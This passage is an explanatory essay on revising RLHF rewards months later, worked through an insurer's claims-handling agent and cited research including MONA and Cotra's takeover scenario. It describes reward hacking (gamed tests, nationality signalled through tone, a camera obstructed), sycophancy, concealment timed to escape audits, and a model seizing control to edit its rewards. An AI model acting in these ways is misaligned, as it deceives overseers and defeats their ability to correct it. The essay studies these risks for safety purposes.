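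Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem in general terms. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the average error, on the new policy's outputs, of a reward model with settings *θ*. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

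where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the best settings for the old and new outputs. Unless the reward model can reproduce human judgment perfectly, the two generally differ once the policy has moved. More rulings on version 1 would only bring the insurer closer to $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, using importance weights to give more weight to outputs the current policy is likely to produce. In the example, retraining would give more weight to cases with three documents, but there would still be no data on cases with eight. This method needs no new labels, but the developer must know how likely the old policy was to produce each output.

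Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model scored the summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% of the time after their method, which used three reward models in succession.

The importance weights probably contributed little to this gain. To keep them from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 22,000 into 1.01. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, and their method also replaces the original reference with the latest policy at each stage. In a separate comparison with one run per method, replacing the reference alone raised the preference rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

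Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs is a more reliable remedy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the RLHF cycle four times with a small language model. In each round they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, again from a larger model standing in for people, and retrained the reward model. The reward model's scores came closer to the simulated preferences each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation, where the reward model's score rises without a real improvement, remained after the fourth.

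Keeping the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. This makes sense because the simulated judge's standard never changed. If the insurer's panel has changed its standard, some old rulings need a new review before training.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original model was safest. When they continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover, even with a better one. The insurer should therefore be wary of building version 5 on version 4, which it trained entirely on provisional scores.

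The insurer can't run these rounds quickly if it relies only on late rulings. Rulings on version 1 can first influence version 5, those on version 5 can first influence version 9, and those on version 9 can first influence version 13. The third round would end on day 720, when version 13 enters service.

If the reward model labels the new decisions itself, its labels may become less reliable as the model being trained changes. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using an image generator that can also judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They froze a copy of the judge and trained the generator to score well with it. They then compared the judge's ranking of new images with that of an outside panel of three programs trained to predict human preferences. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones,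 fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed.

The images still looked coherent and varied, so a quick look wouldn't have revealed the problem. In one, a cat faced the viewer instead of looking out of a window. In another, a white truck had become a van. A frozen reward model for insurance claims could similarly give high scores to decisions that read well but are wrong in one detail.

Chen and Pan then retrained the judge five times on new images it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered a little each time but soon fell again, and its peaks declined from 0.50 to 0.19. A small number of outside scores worked much better. The outside panel scored only one image in 16, mostly those that a copy of the judge that was still being updated scored higher than the frozen judge did. The generator did better on two benchmarks with this method than when an outside judge scored every image. Part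 of this advantage came from a more detailed internal score for the remaining images.

### An update schedule for version 5

Suppose the insurer needs 20 days to train and check a new version. To release version 5 on day 240, it has to stop collecting rulings on day 220, when it has 4,000 rulings on version 1. (Version 6 can also use the remaining 2,000, as well as the first 4,000 on version 2.)

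**Days 180 to 220: rerun the old files.** As each ruling arrives, the insurer gives the stored copy of the file to version 4 and compares its decision with version 1's. It might find the following:

| Version 4's decision | Version 1 ruled right | Version 1 ruled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as version 1's | 3,130 | 130 |
| Different | 470 | 270 |

The 130 repeated mistakes are the most useful for training, because version 4 still makes them. The 270 wrong decisions that version 4 has changed are useful mainly for testing that the old mistakes don't return. Rulings on the 3,130 unchanged good decisions help the reward model learn which decisions to keep.

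The other 740 decisions are new, so the panel has never judged them. If the only options were to pay or refuse, the old ruling would settle these cases too, since a wrong payment means refusal was right. But version 4 may have paid part of the claim, or asked for a medical report that version 1 didn't request.

From day 220 to day 225, the panel judges a random 100 of the 740 changed decisions. It doesn't have to wait another 180 days, because the investigations of the old claims have already established many of the facts. The panel can judge each of version 4's decisions from the stored file, and a separate group can check the decision against those facts. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, about 148 of the 740 are probably wrong. Adding the 130 repeated mistakes gives version 4 an error rate of about 7%, compared with 10% for version 1 on the same claims. Sampling error could move the estimate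 by about 1.5 percentage points either way.

This estimate has gaps. If version 1 paid a claim promptly and version 4 would have refused it, nobody can observe how the claimant's injury would have developed without the money. Version 4 may also have trained on these files with their provisional grades, which would make it look better than it is. The insurer can prevent that by keeping a random tenth of each month's files out of all training and using only those files for the comparison.

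Between days 225 and 235, the insurer retrains the reward model on all 4,000 rulings and the 100 new judgments, then trains version 5 on a mixture of old and recent claims, preferably starting from the original model. As it trains, version 5 writes a new decision for each file and the reward model scores it, so the insurer doesn't need importance weights for version 1's texts. Where the panel has established a plain fact, such as a forged invoice, a program can also check the new decision against it.

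On days 235 to 240, the insurer checks the reward model by having version 5 decide some of that week's claims twice. When the two decisions differ, the panel picks the better one. Suppose the reward model agreed with the panel on 85% of such pairs from version 1. About 50 new pairs would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 70%. Detecting a fall to 80% with the same reliability would take about 430 pairs, so a small sample can reliably detect only a large drop in agreement.

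These pairs should be a random sample. Following Chen and Pan, the insurer can also send the panel extra cases where the old and retrained reward models disagree. These extra cases are useful for training, but including them in the agreement rate would make the reward model look worse than it is.

If agreement has fallen, the panel can judge two more sets of pairs to find out why, both consisting of version 1's decisions:

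| Where agreement has fallen | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Version 5 on new claims only | The policy has moved away from the training data |
| Both versions on new claims, but not version 1 on old claims | The claims have changed |
| All three sets | The panel's standard has changed |

If the model's behavior has changed, the insurer should add the panel's judgments of version 5's decisions to the reward model's data, retrain the reward model, and then train version 5 again from the original model. If the claims have changed, the insurer needs judgments on the new kinds of claim, whichever version decided them. If the panel's standard has changed, the insurer should have the old files judged again before training anything on them.

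## What a model learns when its rewards can be revised months later

A late ruling corrects the score of one old decision, but if a developer revises scores routinely, every action's final score depends on how things look months later. A model trained this way may simply learn to act better, but it may also learn to aim at whatever people will see when they look back.

This idea came up in the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's blog post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). The post describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a very powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. It argues that if Magma races ahead with only basic precautions, Alex is more likely than not to end up taking control from humans. In the post itself, Magma trains Alex to collect as much reward as possible by the end of an episode, which is one attempt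 at a task.

In replies to readers, Cotra described retroactively editing rewards as the natural thing for a company to do, and noted that Carl Shulman had made a similar point in another comment. Cotra presented the practice as a reason to worry and did not recommend it.

### Guess now, correct later

The company rewards each action immediately, using its best guess, then revises the reward as more information arrives. Suppose the insurer's adjuster grades a payment "sound", for a reward of −0.05. The reward falls to −0.40 after a letter from the garage in March, and to −1 after the panel's ruling in July. Each time, the developer applies the new figure in training, with the complications described in the previous section. Cotra expects companies to do this for all actions, not only for disasters, because it would slightly improve every evaluation.

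Revising rewards later has advantages. Training never has to wait, because a usable reward is always available. The revised rewards include consequences that nobody could see at first, so they should make the model better at planning ahead. They also penalise harm that surfaces late. A model gains less from fooling the person who first judges its work if other people will audit that work more carefully afterwards.

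OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows what can happen when immediate approval counts for too much. The new version of the model, which was used in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated test results had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off.

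OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode is still a good argument against relying on immediate approval, but the problem became obvious within days, so revising the reward after a week might have been enough to catch it.

### From late scores to long-range goals

Cotra worries about training in which people keep editing rewards, because it strengthens whatever leads to a high score after the last edit. A model that understands this has a reason to accept a low reward today if it expects a high one later. In the extreme case, it could take a series of badly scored actions that ends with control of the data centre, and then edit its own rewards. Cotra also expects that a large penalty for a failed attempt to seize control would make the model more patient and its behaviour harder to read.

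Late penalties can also teach an agent to conceal things only when audits would miss it. Suppose the agent has 1,000 chances to leave an awkward document out of a claim file, and later audits would expose 900 of these omissions. A version of the agent that leaves documents out only in the other 100 cases is never penalised, and it gets better grades in those cases than a version that leaves nothing out, so training slightly favours it. Better audits would miss fewer cases, but training would still favour omission in the ones they missed.

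Short episodes don't prevent this. The length of an episode is how long the model acts in one attempt, perhaps ten minutes for a simple claim. The span of the reward is how far into the future its consequences count, which is 180 days for the panel's ruling. With *U* for the panel's score, training on the revised reward favours the action *a* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(w_{t+d}) \mid x_t, a\,\big]$$

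where $x_t$ is the claim on day *t* and $w_{t+d}$ is the state of the world when the panel rules. The agent finished its work on day *t*, but its reward depends on the world of day *t* + *d*. Cotra made this point to a reader who expected Alex to be short-sighted: even if an episode lasts an hour, a company would want to compute its reward as long afterwards as possible.

A long span between action and verdict also connects episodes that look separate. Suppose version 1 of a model writes "invoice verified" in a file without checking the invoice. Two months later, version 2 handles a follow-up request on the same claim, reads the note and doesn't ask for the invoice. In July the panel finds nothing wrong with the payment, because nobody obtained the invoice. The revised reward for the first episode is higher because version 2 relied on the note in the second.

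Even so, a model can score well on distant consequences without having a distant goal. If most of the payments that the panel overturns involved unchecked invoices, the agent could learn to phone the garage. It would then do well in July without representing July at all. For revised rewards to produce a long-range goal, several further things would have to be true:

- Pursuing the goal must earn more than simple habits do, for example because the panel changes its rules and an agent that anticipates the change scores higher.
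- The model must sometimes act on that goal during training, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.
- For the goal to concern the verdict itself, the model must know or guess that people will revise its scores.
- The goal must carry over to new situations, including those where nobody is going to check.

Critics doubt that training would make reward itself the goal. In an exchange collected in Cotra's *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, the commenter cfoster0 points out that the reward doesn't exist yet when the model decides. At that moment the model can observe things like a finish line ahead or an opponent in check. cfoster0 argues that such things will probably come to motivate the model first, and that it will then have no reason to replace them with a prediction of reward. Richard Ngo similarly expects models to learn goals fairly close to their training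 data, and thinks it quite possible that they will learn human values. Cotra answers that the post under discussion covers both models that want reward and models that want something else that led to high reward in training.

The objection gets stronger as the delay grows, because a ruling six months away is even less available to the model than a grade tomorrow. But the objection is more about which goals the model learns than how far ahead they reach. An agent trying to keep its customers from ever complaining would also have a long-range goal, and could pursue it by hiding evidence. One critic accepted that revised rewards would lead a model to value longer-term things, but thought it might value a long-term version of making humans happy. The most reasonable reading of the argument seems to be that late revisions probably make a model's goals longer-term, but that it is much less certain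 that the verdict itself becomes the goal.

Both sides argue from how training works, without experiments. Training on quarterly profit hardly changed what Bansal and colleagues' model detected, but the training was too small to settle the disagreement.

The insurer could test for the problem by giving the agent 400 stored claims, half of them with a notice that the panel no longer reviews payments of this size. Suppose the agent phones the garage for 95% of the ordinary claims but only 80% of those with the notice. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it would suggest that the agent is responding to the prospect of review. But the agent might instead have taken the notice as a sign that small claims don't need much care. An agent that recognised the test could also avoid detection by treating both groups the same.

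### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose almost the opposite design. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, MONA trains each action on its own reward only:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The second, $r^A$, is the approval of an overseer, a person or model who estimates how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn actions that help six months later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they should.

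MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score through several steps that only work together. The false "invoice verified" note is an example if a later step by the same agent exploits it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training under MONA gives an agent no incentive to use its current action to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

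The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

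In the second setting, the model reviewed a loan application. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances sceptically. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

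In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but the agent could obstruct the camera with one of the two blocks and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed to plan over more steps to do the task at all. Even when it was very inaccurate, there was a planning length at which the agent did well without obstructing the camera.

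These experiments show clearly how the tricks arise, but the tasks are small. Both language-model settings had only two steps, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is old. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play it. The insurer could lose money in the same way. Suppose a surprise inspection costs $200 and saves $500 over the next half-year, mostly by deterring other fraudsters, but the overseer expects it to save only $150. The MONA reward is −$200 + $150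 = −$50, so the agent stops ordering inspections and the insurer misses a net saving of $300 on each one skipped.

MONA also doesn't help with tricks that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues named flattery as an example, so MONA alone would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. They advised developers to break tasks into steps that people can judge accurately. They also thought that the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA yet.

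### Where late verdicts fit in

In another experiment that bears directly on revised rewards, Farquhar and colleagues kept the short-sighted training in the loan task but replaced the overseer's opinion of the rewritten application with its result. A frozen copy of a model read the text and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Short-sighted training stopped it from cooperating with its own later steps, but it could still exploit the frozen model.

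A reward revised months later has the same weakness, because the action's score again depends on its real consequences. Simulated outcomes, such as those in RLHS, can also reintroduce the problem, although unlike MONA they reduce flattery.

Delay alone doesn't reward the model for steering events after its decision. If the panel rules in July from the file as it stood in January, without knowing what happened afterwards, the action's consequences can't affect its ruling. The insurer already needs to hide the outcome from the panel to prevent outcome bias, and doing so also removes the reward for steering later events. However, the ruling then can't reflect a forgery discovered in March.

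A compromise would be to use that discovery to train the overseer or the reward model. The agent gets its reward immediately from the current reward model, and that reward is never revised. When the July rulings arrive, the insurer uses them to improve the reward model that will score future versions of the agent. To get MONA's protection within a 40-step claim, the insurer also has to train each step on its own score alone, without adding the scores of later steps.

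This removes part of the incentive, because nothing that happens after an action can now change its reward. But training can still reinforce tricks that worked in the past. Suppose 2% of version 1's payments carry the false "invoice verified" note, and the panel rules 4% of these wrong, compared with 10% of otherwise identical payments without the note. A reward model trained on the rulings will score a payment 0.06 points higher if it carries the note. By the RLHF formula used earlier, with *λ* = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of writing the note by $e^{3}$, or about 20. The next version would put the note on 29% of its payments, even though no version planned ahead.

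Farquhar and colleagues anticipate this problem when they rank ways of producing approval. They expect that the overseer should often predict an action's usefulness without seeing what the agent does next. Using a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, allows more strategies but is riskier. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in one of the loan summaries, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up that summary without telling anyone why. A reward model trained on outcomes can likewise score the summary highly without revealing the reason. Farquhar and colleagues base their ranking on reasoning and leave testing it in realistic settings to later work.

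It is safer to have a human overseer learn from the late rulings. An adjuster who studies the July cases can see that unchecked invoices were expensive and start to reward phone calls to the garage. The adjuster has no reason to reward the words "invoice verified" when the log shows no call. But the adjuster will also ignore useful patterns that nobody can explain, which is the same drawback MONA has.

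If the insurer prefers a reward model, it can test the model before training version 5. It takes 200 stored files, adds the note to each, and checks whether the scores rise, much as Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality. This works for a phrase that somebody thought to test, but a signal hidden in the tone of a summary would be much harder to find.

The middle course has a further advantage for serious harm. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old runs weeks later. A developer who penalises only the break-ins that such reviews find could teach a model either to avoid break-ins or to avoid leaving traces. The developer could instead use the discovery to teach the overseer to reject any attempt to enter a system that has refused access. In later training, every such attempt that the overseer can see in the log would then get a low score immediately, including attempts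 that no review would have found.
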